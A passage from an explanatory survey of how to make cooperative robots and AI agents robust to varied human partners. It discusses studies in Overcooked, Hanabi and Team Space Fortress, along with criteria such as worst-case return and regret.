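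The objection is stronger when the surroundings allow only one way to do the task. If a wall on one side of the door means the table fits through only when tilted left, everyone who succeeds will tilt it left, though they may do it at different speeds or need two attempts.

### Whether one person stays the same

Evidence on change within one person comes from *Adaptive Agent Architecture for Real-time Human-Agent Teaming* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2021), which studied people playing a game called Team Space Fortress with artificial agents. Two spaceships attack a fortress protected by a shield. One, the bait, flies close enough for the fortress to fire at it. Firing lowers the shield, which lets the other ship, the shooter, attack from behind. The team's score is the number of fortresses it destroys per minute.

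The researchers prepared nine bait agents and seven shooter agents, and obtained usable data from 29 people playing as bait and 25 playing as shooter. Each person played five sessions of three one-minute games, with a different agent in each session. To describe a person's play, the researchers calculated how probable her actions would have been under each prepared policy for her role. For a recording of T steps, the similarity to policy π is

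(1/T) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the action the person took in state sₜ. The policy with the highest value is the closest match.

By this measure, people played differently from one another, and the same person played differently with different partners. The closest match could even change within a game. In one example, a person playing as bait resembled several policies in turn within a minute, although one remained the best match on average. Some of this variation may be noise, because a few seconds of play can resemble the wrong policy by chance.

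Ni and colleagues then built an agent that identified the closest match from recent play and switched to the shooter or bait policy that had worked best with it. In a pilot with 47 people, this agent scored slightly higher than the best fixed agents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Versions that used about the last 27 seconds of play tended to do better than those that used the last 5, which Ni and colleagues attribute to having more evidence. This result also suggests that knowing a person's average style was at least as useful as knowing her latest change of tactics, although the pilot was too small to confirm this.

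Household routines unfold over days instead of minutes. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated robot that helps one person throughout the day. Each hour the person starts an activity, such as a morning workout, and the robot has to work out what else she will do and how to help. At the end of the day, she tells the robot which of its guesses were useful. In most of the experiments, a language model with an assigned personality played the person.

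Two smaller tests involved real people. In one, six people recorded their intentions over five days, and a language model turned these into household tasks for the simulation. In the other, six people took part live, choosing objects and movements and typing their responses. The researchers measured the robot's success on the last day in four settings of increasing difficulty, where 1 was a perfect score.

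| Setting | People's recorded days | People taking part live |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same home | 0.498 | 0.488 |
| Same person, different homes | 0.471 | 0.467 |
| Different people, same home | 0.426 | 0.431 |
| Different people, different homes | 0.322 | 0.349 |

The results show no clear sign that people are more predictable in a live session than in their own homes, where plans, moods and the weather affect what they do. The robot was slightly more successful with the recorded days in two settings and with the live sessions in the other two, and the largest difference was 0.027. The robot's success is only an indirect measure of how consistent people are, and the test included very few people. The test also left out variation in how people move, because the simulation carried out the movements.

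These results challenge the premise that people do not repeat themselves. If a robot can learn someone's habits in a few days and then help her about equally well in both conditions, the remaining variation may not matter much. But this objection applies more to predicting that she will want her yoga mat at nine o'clock than to predicting when she will lift her end of a table. A small difference in timing would go unnoticed with the mat but could pull the table out of her hands.

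Results with simulated people in the same study suggest that learning one person's habits doesn't help much with the next person. Experience with one person in four homes raised the robot's success with that person in a fifth home from 0.269 to 0.465. Experience with three people raised its success with a fourth from 0.258 to 0.343. When Ma and colleagues stopped the robot from learning about personality, its success fell from 0.505 to 0.481 with one person in one home, but from 0.439 to 0.239 when three people took turns there. They deliberately gave the simulated people different personalities, so the results measure the effect of such differences but don't show how common they are.

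### People who learn the robot's ways

Human partners can also make a rigid robot look better than it is. In Cramped Room, the agents that Carroll and colleagues trained without human data kept to one path when carrying soup, even if a person was blocking it. People learned to keep out of the way. Carroll and colleagues think this is one reason their agent's advantage was smaller with real people than with the human model, which could not learn.

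Yu and colleagues similarly note that people asked to score as highly as possible may simply adapt to the agent's strategy, so they also let people play freely and rank the agents by helpfulness. The agent that had trained with varied preferences ranked highest. A high score alone could mean that the robot coordinated well or that a patient person did most of the adjusting.

If people adapt anyway, the designer could train them on purpose. In *cross-training*, members of a human team practise one another's jobs so that each learns what the others need. In 2013, Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah developed a version in which a person and a robot swap roles during practice. This challenges the first premise, because after enough practice the robot and the person have trained together. A furniture factory could reasonably give a worker and a robot an hour to practise if they will be carrying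 tables together for the next year.

Instructions are a simpler alternative. Designers could label the robot to tell people that it always goes through the door first. This would remove one conflict without any machine learning, but people can follow the same instruction in different ways. Ni and colleagues gave every player in Team Space Fortress a role and taught them the same basic strategy, but their play still varied.

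Training the person does not help a robot whose partners change constantly. A hospital robot may meet a visitor only once, with no time for practice. Even in a factory, a trained worker will sometimes be ill, and her replacement will not know the convention she learned. Training can therefore reduce how often the robot encounters unfamiliar behaviour, but the robot must still be able to handle it in workplaces where strangers may take over.

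### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

A fitted policy can fail badly when partners vary, at least between artificial agents. In Team Space Fortress, one shooter always tried to stay on the opposite side of the fortress from the bait. With one bait, it destroyed 8.2 fortresses per minute, the best result of any pair tested. With another, which had trained to play defensively, it destroyed only 2.1. A different shooter managed 5.7 with that defensive bait. Both of the first shooter's partners were competent, so its low score came from the combination.

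The results with people suggest the same thing. Ni and colleagues found that teams did better when the person's play was closer to the policy that best complemented the agent's. The correlation was 0.64 for people playing as bait and 0.83 for those playing as shooter. Skill could explain some of this, because a person who played more like an agent may have been a better player. The prepared agents were much better at the game than most people. Pairs of agents destroyed 6.03 fortresses per minute on average, compared with 2.60 for pairs of people in earlier research.

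Failures like these could have two causes. The partners may be following conventions that clash, as when one tilts the table left and the other tilts it right. Or the robot's partner may have done something harmless that puts the robot in a situation it never encountered in training. For example, if a person stops halfway through the door to adjust her grip, and nobody stopped there during training, the robot may not know how to continue.

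Gessler and colleagues separated these causes with a variant of the cat and dog game. One player, Alice, sees the animal and presses any of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights up. The other player, Bob, can therefore always name the animal by checking whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even. He doesn't need to know which button Alice prefers.

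Self-play agents still failed with partners they had not trained with. Each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs his own Alice used, so he had not learned how to respond when a different one lit up. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random had wider experience and guessed correctly with every partner, without anyone having to learn a convention.

Gessler and colleagues tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked has this cause. They paired their ten separately trained agents and saved every tenth state of the resulting games. They then trained ten agents by self-play again, but started each training game from one of the saved states. They repeated the process ten times, collecting new states as the agents improved. The agents never trained with one another, so they had no chance to agree on a convention, but they practiced in the kinds of situations their future partners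 would create.

| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score after training from saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Cross-play scores rose sharply in the three kitchens where separately trained agents had done badly. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most of the failure came from unfamiliar states and that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. This also casts doubt on the usual reading of Carroll and colleagues' experiment, because their human model may have helped mainly by reaching more situations than a self-play partner did.

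Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2019 and thought it possible but unlikely. They pointed to a planning agent that recalculated the best joint plan after every step, so no position could be unfamiliar to it. It still did much worse with the stand-in for a person than with a copy of itself. Much of the drop seemed to occur because it planned for a fast, efficient partner, while people move more slowly. They could run this agent in only two kitchens, and never with real people, but Gessler and colleagues' explanation cannot account for its failure.

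The result also depends on information that a robot designer would not have. The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together, and a designer can't record the situations that future customers will create. The cross-play tests also involved only agents produced by one training method, and those agents probably differ from one another less than people do.

Wider experience is also no longer enough when one partner knows something the other needs. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and a wrong dish loses points. In one kitchen, that cook can pay to show the recipe to her partner. Self-play agents avoided the payment by inventing private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter. They scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with strangers. Training from saved states raised the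 score with strangers only to −17. It helped more in a kitchen where a cook could infer the recipe from the ingredients her partner put in the pot. There, it raised the score with strangers from 36 to 112, still well below the self-play score of about 170.

### What is left of the argument

The objection about unfamiliar states mainly affects what robustness requires. A robot still needs to be robust, because if it freezes when someone stops in the doorway, it has failed with a plausible partner, whatever the cause. The remedy may be easier than the original argument suggests, since the designer could start practice runs with the table at odd angles and in awkward places, without simulating the many kinds of people who might have put it there. When conventions clash or information is missing, the robot instead has to find out what its partner is doing or choose an action that works either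 way.

The argument also needs an assumption, missing from its four premises, about how much return a robot loses by adapting to its partner. Suppose 70% of people tilt the table to the left. A robot that always tilts left earns 1 with them and 0 with everyone else, for an average of 0.7. A robot that waits to sense which way the person tilts and then follows earns only 0.9 because of the delay, but it earns this with everyone. It does better on average as long as fewer than 90% of people tilt left.

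If 80% of the people who would have tilted right notice what the robot is doing and follow it, the robot that always tilts left earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 on average, more than the careful one. By this calculation, fitting the robot to the majority is the better choice, because most of the minority will adapt. But the return measures only whether the table gets through the door, so it leaves out the effort of the people who had to change their ways. The average also obscures the 6% of people who get stuck every time. Whether the designer should accept that depends on how she defines robustness, in particular whether she cares about the average partner or the worst one.

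The argument also does not show that current methods can produce a policy that works across the whole range. A robot that adapts to each partner can be hard to train. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents designed to learn about a new partner from the record of their games together. In the newer version of Overcooked, these agents often scored below simple random baselines with unfamiliar partners and showed no clear improvement as play continued. The researchers kept each simulated partner's policy fixed to make the test easier to interpret, whereas a person would have been learning about the agent at the same time.

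## What it means for a policy to be robust to partners

Whether a policy is robust depends on which partners the designer considers and how she combines the robot's results with each of them. She can combine the results in at least four ways. In the formulas below, π₁ is again the robot's policy, π₂ is the policy of one partner from a stated set, w(π₂) is the share of partners who follow π₂, and J*(π₂) is the return of the best response to π₂.

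| Criterion | Formula | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Σ w(π₂) J(π₁, π₂) | A high value |
| Worst-case return | min J(π₁, π₂) | A high value |
| Maximum regret | max [J*(π₂) − J(π₁, π₂)] | A low value |
| Best-response ratio | J(π₁, π₂) / J*(π₂), for each partner | Values near 1 |

The sum, minimum and maximum run over all partners in the set. *Regret* with a partner is the return the robot loses by not playing the best response to that partner.

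Suppose a removal firm rents out a carrying robot and measures its return in tables moved per hour. Group P, 80% of the firm's customers, are fit people who could move 10 tables an hour with the best possible robot. Group Q, the other 20%, need frequent rests and could move at most 4. The robot cannot tell the groups apart, and the firm can choose from three policies. Policy S keeps up a fast pace, H stops every few steps, and M walks at a moderate pace.

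| Policy | Return with P | Return with Q | Mean return | Worst-case return | Maximum regret | Ratio with P | Ratio with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 0 | **8.0** | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| H | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | **4** | 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| M | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 | **2** | 0.8 | 0.5 |

S has the highest mean: it gives four customers in five the best possible service but is useless to the fifth. H has the best worst case, because everyone can move at least 4 tables an hour, but the fit customers move half as many as they could. M has the lowest maximum regret, because nobody loses more than 2 tables an hour compared with the robot that suits them best. However, a loss of 2 tables is half of what people in group Q could have moved and only a fifth of what people in group P could have.

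The best-response ratio shows this difference, but it gives one number per partner, so the designer still has to combine the numbers. Averaged over customers, the ratio is highest for S (0.80). If the two groups count equally, it is highest for H (0.75), and if only the lowest ratio counts, H and M tie. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, uses a measure of this kind because a mean return doesn't show how much better the agent could have done, and because some partners are more capable than others. It recommends reporting the spread of results across partners as well as the average. The ratio makes little sense when returns can be negative, as in a kitchen game that deducts points for wrong dishes.

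The criteria also require different information. To use the mean, the firm has to know the size of each group, because S has the highest mean only when group Q makes up less than half of the customers. M is best between 50% and 60%, and H is best above that. The worst case requires only a list of partners. Regret and the ratio also require a best response to each partner, which the designer usually has to estimate by training a separate policy for each one.

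### Choosing the training partners by the worst case

A designer who trains a robot with simulated partners has to decide how often each one appears. Designers often give them equal shares, but this prepares the robot for a world in which the partners are equally common. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) assumes that the designer knows nothing about the real shares, so its training program searches for the shares least favourable to the robot.

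Their algorithm starts with equal shares and then alternates between two steps. It measures how the robot does with each partner and gives more training games to those with whom it does badly. It then adjusts the robot's policy to raise the mean return under the new shares. In effect, the learner plays a game against an opponent who sets the shares w:

max over π₁ of min over w of Σ w(π₂) J(π₁, π₂)

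If the set of partners is finite, a policy that solves this game has the highest possible worst-case return with that set. A second version of the algorithm uses regret to measure how badly the policy does, and its solution has the lowest possible maximum regret.

In the removal firm's case, the regret version would settle on a mix with 50% to 60% of training games played with group Q, though only 20% of customers belong to it. M has the highest mean return under that mix. The version based on worst-case return would use group Q for every training game and arrive at H. But the robot would then never practise with group P, so training would give it no incentive to go faster with them.

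Villin and colleagues compared two training objectives in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with nine training partners. Training to maximize the worst-case score concentrated on a partner that always defects. The resulting policy earned at least 3 points with every training partner, but its maximum regret was 9 because it had not learned what to do when the other player cooperated. Training to minimize maximum regret produced a policy that guaranteed only 2.26 points but had a maximum regret of 3.79.

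The worst-case version has another weakness. Suppose one simulated partner sits on the table and never moves. Every robot earns 0 with this partner, so the algorithm could use it in every training game and the robot would learn nothing. Under the regret version, the algorithm would not choose this partner, because no robot could have done better and so the regret is always zero.

A larger experiment used a cooking game with two kitchens. Villin and colleagues trained two populations of ten simulated cooks in the same way but from different random seeds. The cooks varied in the weight they gave their partner's reward and in how strongly they avoided penalties. One population provided the training partners, and the other provided the held-out partners for the test below.

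| How the learner trained | Mean return | Worst-case return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares chosen by worst-case return | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Shares chosen by regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Equal shares | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Both minimax versions did better than equal shares on all three measures. The differences between the two versions in worst-case return and regret are too small to matter with only three training runs per method. Part of their advantage over equal shares probably has little to do with robustness. Training with equal shares aims directly at a high mean return with the training partners, but it scored 209.7 on that measure, compared with 266.9 for the worst-case version, so it evidently did not produce the best policy available. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the shares works like a curriculum and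 speeds up learning.

The worst-case return of the best method was 225.3 with the training partners and 66.0 with the held-out ones, although the two populations differed only in their random seeds. The guarantee covers the training set, and Villin and colleagues can extend it only to partners who closely resemble someone in it. If a new partner's action probabilities differ from a training partner's by a total of less than ε in every situation, the robot's return with the two differs by less than

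εT²R/2

where T is the number of steps and R the largest reward in one step. In a 400-step game worth 20 points per soup, an ε of just 0.01 allows a difference of 16,000 points, while good teams score a few hundred. For tasks of that length, the bound is too loose to be useful.

### Putting a limit on harm

A low return could mean that the robot was slow or that it dropped a table on someone's foot. A designer who cares about the difference can set a separate limit on the harm. Zorzi and colleagues do this with a method called Seldonian optimisation. The designer writes a function g that is zero or more when the robot's average behaviour is acceptable, for example when it has few enough collisions. She also chooses δ, the risk she will accept of approving a policy that breaks the limit. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return that satisfies

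Pr(g(π₁) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm chooses a policy from a list of candidates rather than training one, using records of earlier work with the same partners. From one part of the records, it estimates how the environment responds to actions and which of several listed types each partner belongs to. It uses the rest to estimate how each candidate would have behaved, giving more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would have been likely to take. It then calculates a cautious lower bound on g for each candidate and discards those whose bound is too low. If none are left, it returns "No Solution", and the removal firm knows not to send the robot out.

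The guarantee holds only if the partners stay the same and the designer knows which policies the robot followed when it collected the records. A wrong guess about a partner's type matters less, since it makes the estimates noisier without biasing them. Because g is an average over episodes with the recorded partners, the guarantee does not rule out a single bad accident or cover a new customer.

Zorzi and colleagues tested the algorithm in three small simulations without people. In the simplest, a method that picked the candidate with the highest estimated return chose one that broke the limit 10% to 25% of the time, while their algorithm never did. In the two larger simulations, the algorithm needed about 5,000 recorded episodes before it regularly approved any policy. A factory might collect that many records with one worker, although her habits would probably change over 5,000 tables.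 A removal firm could not collect that many with one customer, because the move would be finished long before then.

### Why the set of partners needs limits

Robustness is a less useful criterion if the set of partners includes every conceivable one. In one round of the game with ten equal levers, that set would include, for each lever, a partner who always pulls it. With these ten partners, both worst-case return and maximum regret favour pulling a lever at random, which earns 0.1 on average with each of them. If the set also includes someone who refuses to pull any lever, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so worst-case return can no longer be used to tell a good robot from a bad one.

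More rounds help if the partner always pulls the same lever, but they may not help if the partner reacts to the robot. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show this with a simple game in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. In a table-carrying version of the game, one partner tilts left for as long as the robot does, and they score 2 per trip. If the robot ever tilts right, this partner insists on taking the legs off before every later trip, which always works but scores only 1. Another partner does the same with left and right reversed. The robot could score 2 on every trip if it knew which partner it had. Otherwise it has to guess a tilt on the first trip, and a wrong guess lowers the score by 1 on every later trip. The best average it can guarantee is 1.5, by choosing at random.

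Loftin and Oliehoek admit that such unforgiving partners may seem unrealistic in cooperative work, though a person could well fall back on a safe method after a bad start. They also prove a result for more forgiving partners. Whatever has happened before, if the robot commits to one action for good, its long-run average return with such a partner is the same as if it had done so from the beginning. Even so, in a game with N equal levers and endless rounds, for every learning algorithm there is a partner of this kind with whom its average loss per round is at least

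½ [(N − 2)/N − d]²

where N is at least 3 and d can be as small as one likes. With ten levers, this comes to almost 0.32 out of a possible 1. The partner can keep increasing how long the robot has to stay with one lever before it responds, so no trial is ever long enough to show what the lever is worth.

Some existing algorithms eventually match the best fixed choice if there is a known kind of limit on how long the partner takes to respond. This assumption excludes some ordinary ways of learning. For example, a person who matches whichever tilt the robot has used most often so far has no such limit. After 100 trips with a left tilt, she will need more than 100 trips with a right tilt before she switches. A designer who says a robot is robust therefore has to specify which people it is robust to, including how quickly they adapt and how they react to a bad start.

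### How much human error to plan for

The designer also has to decide how many mistakes to expect. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) varies this assumption in a computer game. A person and a robot move around a grid of twelve squares with two broken devices in the top corners. To repair one, the person has to fetch a component from a toolbox, and then both have to start the repair on the same square at the same time. The robot also has to service a third device alone, and it doesn't know which broken device the person wants to repair first.

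The robot's planner used no human data. It first worked out how valuable each joint action would be if the person could control both players. It then assumed that the probability of each joint action was proportional to

exp(Q/T)

where Q is the action's value and T is a setting called the temperature. As T approaches 0, the simulated person chooses only the best actions. At higher temperatures, she makes more mistakes. Finally, the planner computed a best response to the whole range of simulated behaviour. This maximises the mean return, so any robustness comes from how much variety the range includes.

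You et al. first tested the robots with simulated people generated at T = 0.5. A robot policy planned jointly with an ideal partner never completed the task with these simulated people. The researchers then invited ten people to play eight rounds of up to 30 steps with each of three robots.

| Temperature assumed by the planner | Success with simulated people | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|
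| 0 | 14% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% |

People often forgot to pick up a component and had to go back for it. The robot whose plan assumed near-perfect partners had no plan for this and got stuck repeating itself. Three people never completed the task with it, and nobody completed more than three of the eight rounds. With the other two robots, everyone completed more than four rounds.

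The middle setting, 0.3, did best with real people, but the evidence that it is better than 0.5 is weak. Each robot played 80 rounds, all with the same ten people, and the difference was about five rounds. Six of the ten preferred the 0.3 robot and four preferred the 0.5 robot. The result is much clearer for the robot that allowed for no mistakes, which came last on both success and preference.

The simulated people favoured the 0.5 robot, which is unsurprising because You and colleagues generated them at the same temperature. A robot can look more robust than it is when its test partners are simulated under the same assumptions used to build it.

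### Testing with held-out partners, proxies and people

Researchers try to avoid this problem by testing with partners that are increasingly independent of the training. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), for example, first uses self-play and cross-play, then held-out artificial partners and models of human players, and finally live people. Held-out partners take little effort to produce, but they may still share habits that come from the method that produced them. Generating partners that differ in useful ways is a separate problem.

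A *human proxy* is a model that stands in for a person during a test. The proxies used in many Overcooked studies imitate a small set of recorded games, and *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) notes that the quality and quantity of those recordings limit how well the proxies play. Its evaluation therefore also included skilled artificial partners. A robot tested with a poor proxy can score badly because it fails to cope with mistakes that no person would make.

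In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi played by people in an online community. They first trained models to imitate these players. When copies of the models played together, they lost all their lives and scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games, because they played poorly from unfamiliar positions. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour, reduced zero scores to at most 0.34% of games.

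Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the proxies still played like people by having them predict moves in games they had not trained on. In two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the original imitators' did. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did. In the two-player data, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the two proxies did on 45% and 48%.

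Anyone can enter an agent in the challenge, but the proxies stay on the organisers' server, and each entry gets 1,000 games with them. This makes it hard to tailor an agent to the test. Entrants may train on 3,079 published games, of which 1,858 are for two players. The first two-player results included these:

| Agent | Uses the published human games | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
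| Off-Belief Learning | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation model | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
| Trained with a population of self-play agents | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.12 | 0 |

The population-trained agent and the Other-Play agent have almost the same mean, but Other-Play's median is 3 points higher. This suggests that Other-Play more often either coordinates well or fails badly, which would matter to a designer concerned with the worst case. The best agent used no human games. Human data can still help if there is enough of it, since a best response to an imitator trained on the full dataset scored 22.59.

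All the recorded players used the H-Group conventions, a large collection of Hanabi techniques that members of the community learn and combine. The proxies therefore represent people who already share many conventions, so a high score with them is weak evidence of how well a policy would play with a beginner. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the final check on the proxies has to be games with live people, which they had not yet run.

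The mix of people also matters in live tests. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two Hanabi agents with experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. All of them played with a range of unfamiliar people, and random usernames hid who was an agent. Both agents had higher overall scores than the experts, but the agents tended to do better with non-experts, while experts did best with other experts. The groups were small, so the pattern is uncertain, but this is another case where an overall average could favour a partner that is worse for some people.

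Live tests can also record whether people liked their partner. In 2021, Siu and colleagues reported from a study of Hanabi that people do not always prefer the partner with which their team scores higher. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes similar earlier work on the game, in which agents with hand-written rules performed slightly worse than learned agents but people still considered them better teammates. This may be because the designers of those rules deliberately followed human conventions.

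Scores and ratings sometimes improve together. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), people played with three agents, and the new one improved both task performance and ratings. Its coordination was rated 5.01 out of 7, compared with 3.68 and 3.26 for the others. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a study of a cooking game with data from 119 people, the new agent scored higher than both comparison agents, but the reported gains in trust and in how smoothly the team worked were over only one of them.

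A designer who wants to include people's preferences in the reward must first measure them. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires for this purpose, developed with data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person and with two kinds of agent. A proxy trained on recorded moves cannot fill in such a questionnaire, so this part of the test still requires live people, even if the proxy is very accurate.

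## Which differences between training partners matter

A designer who can't record thousands of games with real people has to train the robot with simulated partners. Most designers first build a *partner population*, a set of simulated partners that do the task in different ways. They then freeze the partners' policies and train the robot with one partner, drawn at random, in each episode. Training therefore favours the robot policy with the highest mean return over the whole population. Freezing the partners forces the robot to adjust to them, whereas if they kept learning, they and the robot could all settle on one convention.

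The result depends on the population of training partners, and partners can differ in ways that don't matter to the robot. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cat are three simulated partners for carrying the table. Ann changes her grip every few steps, while Bea and Cat keep theirs. Ann and Bea tilt the table left in the doorway, and Cat tilts it right.

| Robot's policy | Ann: shifting grip, tilts left | Bea: steady grip, tilts left | Cat: steady grip, tilts right |
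|---|---|---|---|
| Always tilt left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always tilt right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait, then follow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The same response works best with Ann and Bea, but Cat needs a different one. A program that compared recordings of their movements would instead single out Ann, because she acts differently from the others throughout the trip, while Bea and Cat differ from each other only in the doorway.

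Adding the wrong kind of variety can make the robot worse. With these three partners, waiting earns 0.9 on average and always tilting left earns 0.67. If the designer adds eight partners who all tilt left but each shift their grip in a new way, always tilting left earns 10/11, or about 0.91. Training then favours a robot that gets stuck every time it works with Cat.

### Different seeds and levels of skill

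Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built their population from ordinary self-play. They trained 32 agents in Overcooked that differed only in their random seed, since separate runs can arrive at different conventions. From each agent's training they kept three versions: the untrained network, a copy that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gave them partners with different levels of skill without extra training. They called the method Fictitious Co-Play.

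The less skilled copies made a large difference. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per simulated game across five kitchens. The human model imitated recorded games.

| Partners in training | With a human model | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Finished agents and earlier copies | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |
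| Earlier copies and varied network designs | 9.9 | 8.4 |

Differences in skill matter because they change the best response. If the other cook stands still, the learner has to fetch the onions and plates itself, and a learner that has practised only with experts may wait for help. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people stood still for much of the game. Agents trained with weak partners were familiar with this behaviour, but self-play agents were not. Their learner also used the two cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

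Drawing training partners from more runs helped up to a point. When paired with the human model, the learner delivered 8.4 soups if its training partners came from 4 runs, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. The difference between 32 and 128 runs is smaller than the variation between learners trained with different seeds.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with different agents in a random order. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any of three other agents:

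- one trained with a model of human play (t = 7.8),
- one from a population of 32 agents that all learned together (t = 8.2),
- one trained by self-play (t = 12.3).

All three differences had p < 0.001, as did the advantage over a version trained without the earlier copies. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, but the evidence was weaker, particularly in the comparison with the agent trained with a human model (p = 0.047).

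The study was an influential argument that designers can do without human data, but its comparison was uneven. Its human model learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, while the model in Carroll and colleagues' earlier experiment learned from half of about 16. A better human model might have narrowed the gap.

### Partners with preferences of their own

The half-trained copies in Fictitious Co-Play are poor cooks, but they have trained only to raise the team's score, so none of them prefers tomato soup for its own sake. The hidden-utility method of Yu and colleagues, whose agent could help the tomato cooks in Distant Tomato, adds such preferences by giving a simulated partner a private reward. The designer lists events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draws a random weight for each. The partner learns to maximise the weighted total while a teammate pursues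 the team's real reward. The learner later trains with many such partners without seeing their weights.

Such preferences can change the best response, but the method depends on which events the designer lists. The population will not include a partner who keeps away from hot pots unless a listed event depends on how close she is to one.

### Partners who need different responses

*Best-response diversity* looks directly for partners like Ann and Cat. The training program creates pairs, each consisting of a simulated partner and a companion policy that stands in for the best response to that partner. It rewards a high return within each pair and a low return when the pairs swap companions. In its simplest form, with partner policies π₂¹ and π₂² and companions β¹ and β², the program maximises

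J(β¹, π₂¹) + J(β², π₂²) − J(β¹, π₂²) − J(β², π₂¹)

Ann and Bea score 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, because the same companion works with both. Ann and Cat score 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. Differences in grip don't affect the score.

Arrasy Rahman, Jiaxun Cui and Peter Stone took this idea further with the *minimum coverage set*, the smallest set of robot policies that contains a best response to every partner. For Ann, Bea and Cat, the set has two policies, always tilting left and always tilting right, so the robot needs to practise only with Cat and one of the others. Their algorithm pairs each training partner with a robot policy, which must do better with that partner than any other policy in the set does, by a fixed margin. A population that included both Ann and Bea would break this rule because the same policy is best for both.

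Nobody can list every possible partner for a real task, so the algorithm can only approximate the set. Even with the set, the robot has to work out which partner it has met. For example, a robot that can tilt either way still has to find out whether it is working with Ann or Cat.

### Partners who learn to fail

A serious side effect of rewarding incompatibility is that partners can learn to fail on purpose with unfamiliar teammates. Suppose the program starts with Ann and Bea and tries to raise their score of 0. Bea could usefully learn to tilt right. But each could instead learn her own secret signal, such as tapping the table a certain number of times, and put her end down if the robot doesn't tap back correctly. They would still work perfectly with their own companions and fail with each other's, so the score would rise to 2, just as if Bea had learned to tilt right.

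This is *self-sabotage*. Researchers have seen it in Hanabi, where agents trained to be incompatible deliberately played unplayable cards with strangers. Once Bea has put her end down, she teaches the learner almost nothing, like the partner who sat on the table. At most, the learner could learn the right number of taps, which no real person will expect.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in a five-round game. Two agents earned 1 point in each round if both chose heads or both chose tails. Either could also choose a third action, which lost the team 1 point and ended the game. Partners trained to maximise the learner's regret over the whole game chose the third action almost every time in more than a third of the 341 situations where the game could continue. Partners trained with the paper's new method almost never chose it.

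The older objective does not distinguish a partner who is hard to work with from one who is impossible to work with. Suppose the robot has tilted the table the wrong way and switches half the time. If its partner is stubborn and keeps her own tilt, the robot can still earn 0.8 when it switches. A saboteur instead puts the table down.

| | Stubborn partner | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return from the start | 1 | 1 |
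| Robot's return | 0.4 | 0 |
| Regret from the start | 0.6 | 1 |
| Best possible return after the tilts clash | 0.8 | 0 |
| Regret after the tilts clash | 0.4 | 0 |

The saboteur causes more regret when regret is measured from the start, so the program favours her. Adding a bonus for competence doesn't solve this. The bonus equals λ times the best return that anyone could earn with the partner from the start. If returns run from 0 to 1, a λ of 1 guarantees that the resulting partner can reach at least 0.5 with a suitable teammate, and a λ of 9 guarantees 0.9. The saboteur meets both thresholds because she works perfectly with a robot that never tilts the wrong way.

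ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from states that the partner reaches during the task with either the learner or its own best response. In the example, if the start and the clash count equally, each partner causes a total regret of 1. The stubborn partner then scores higher because of the bonus for competence after the clash.

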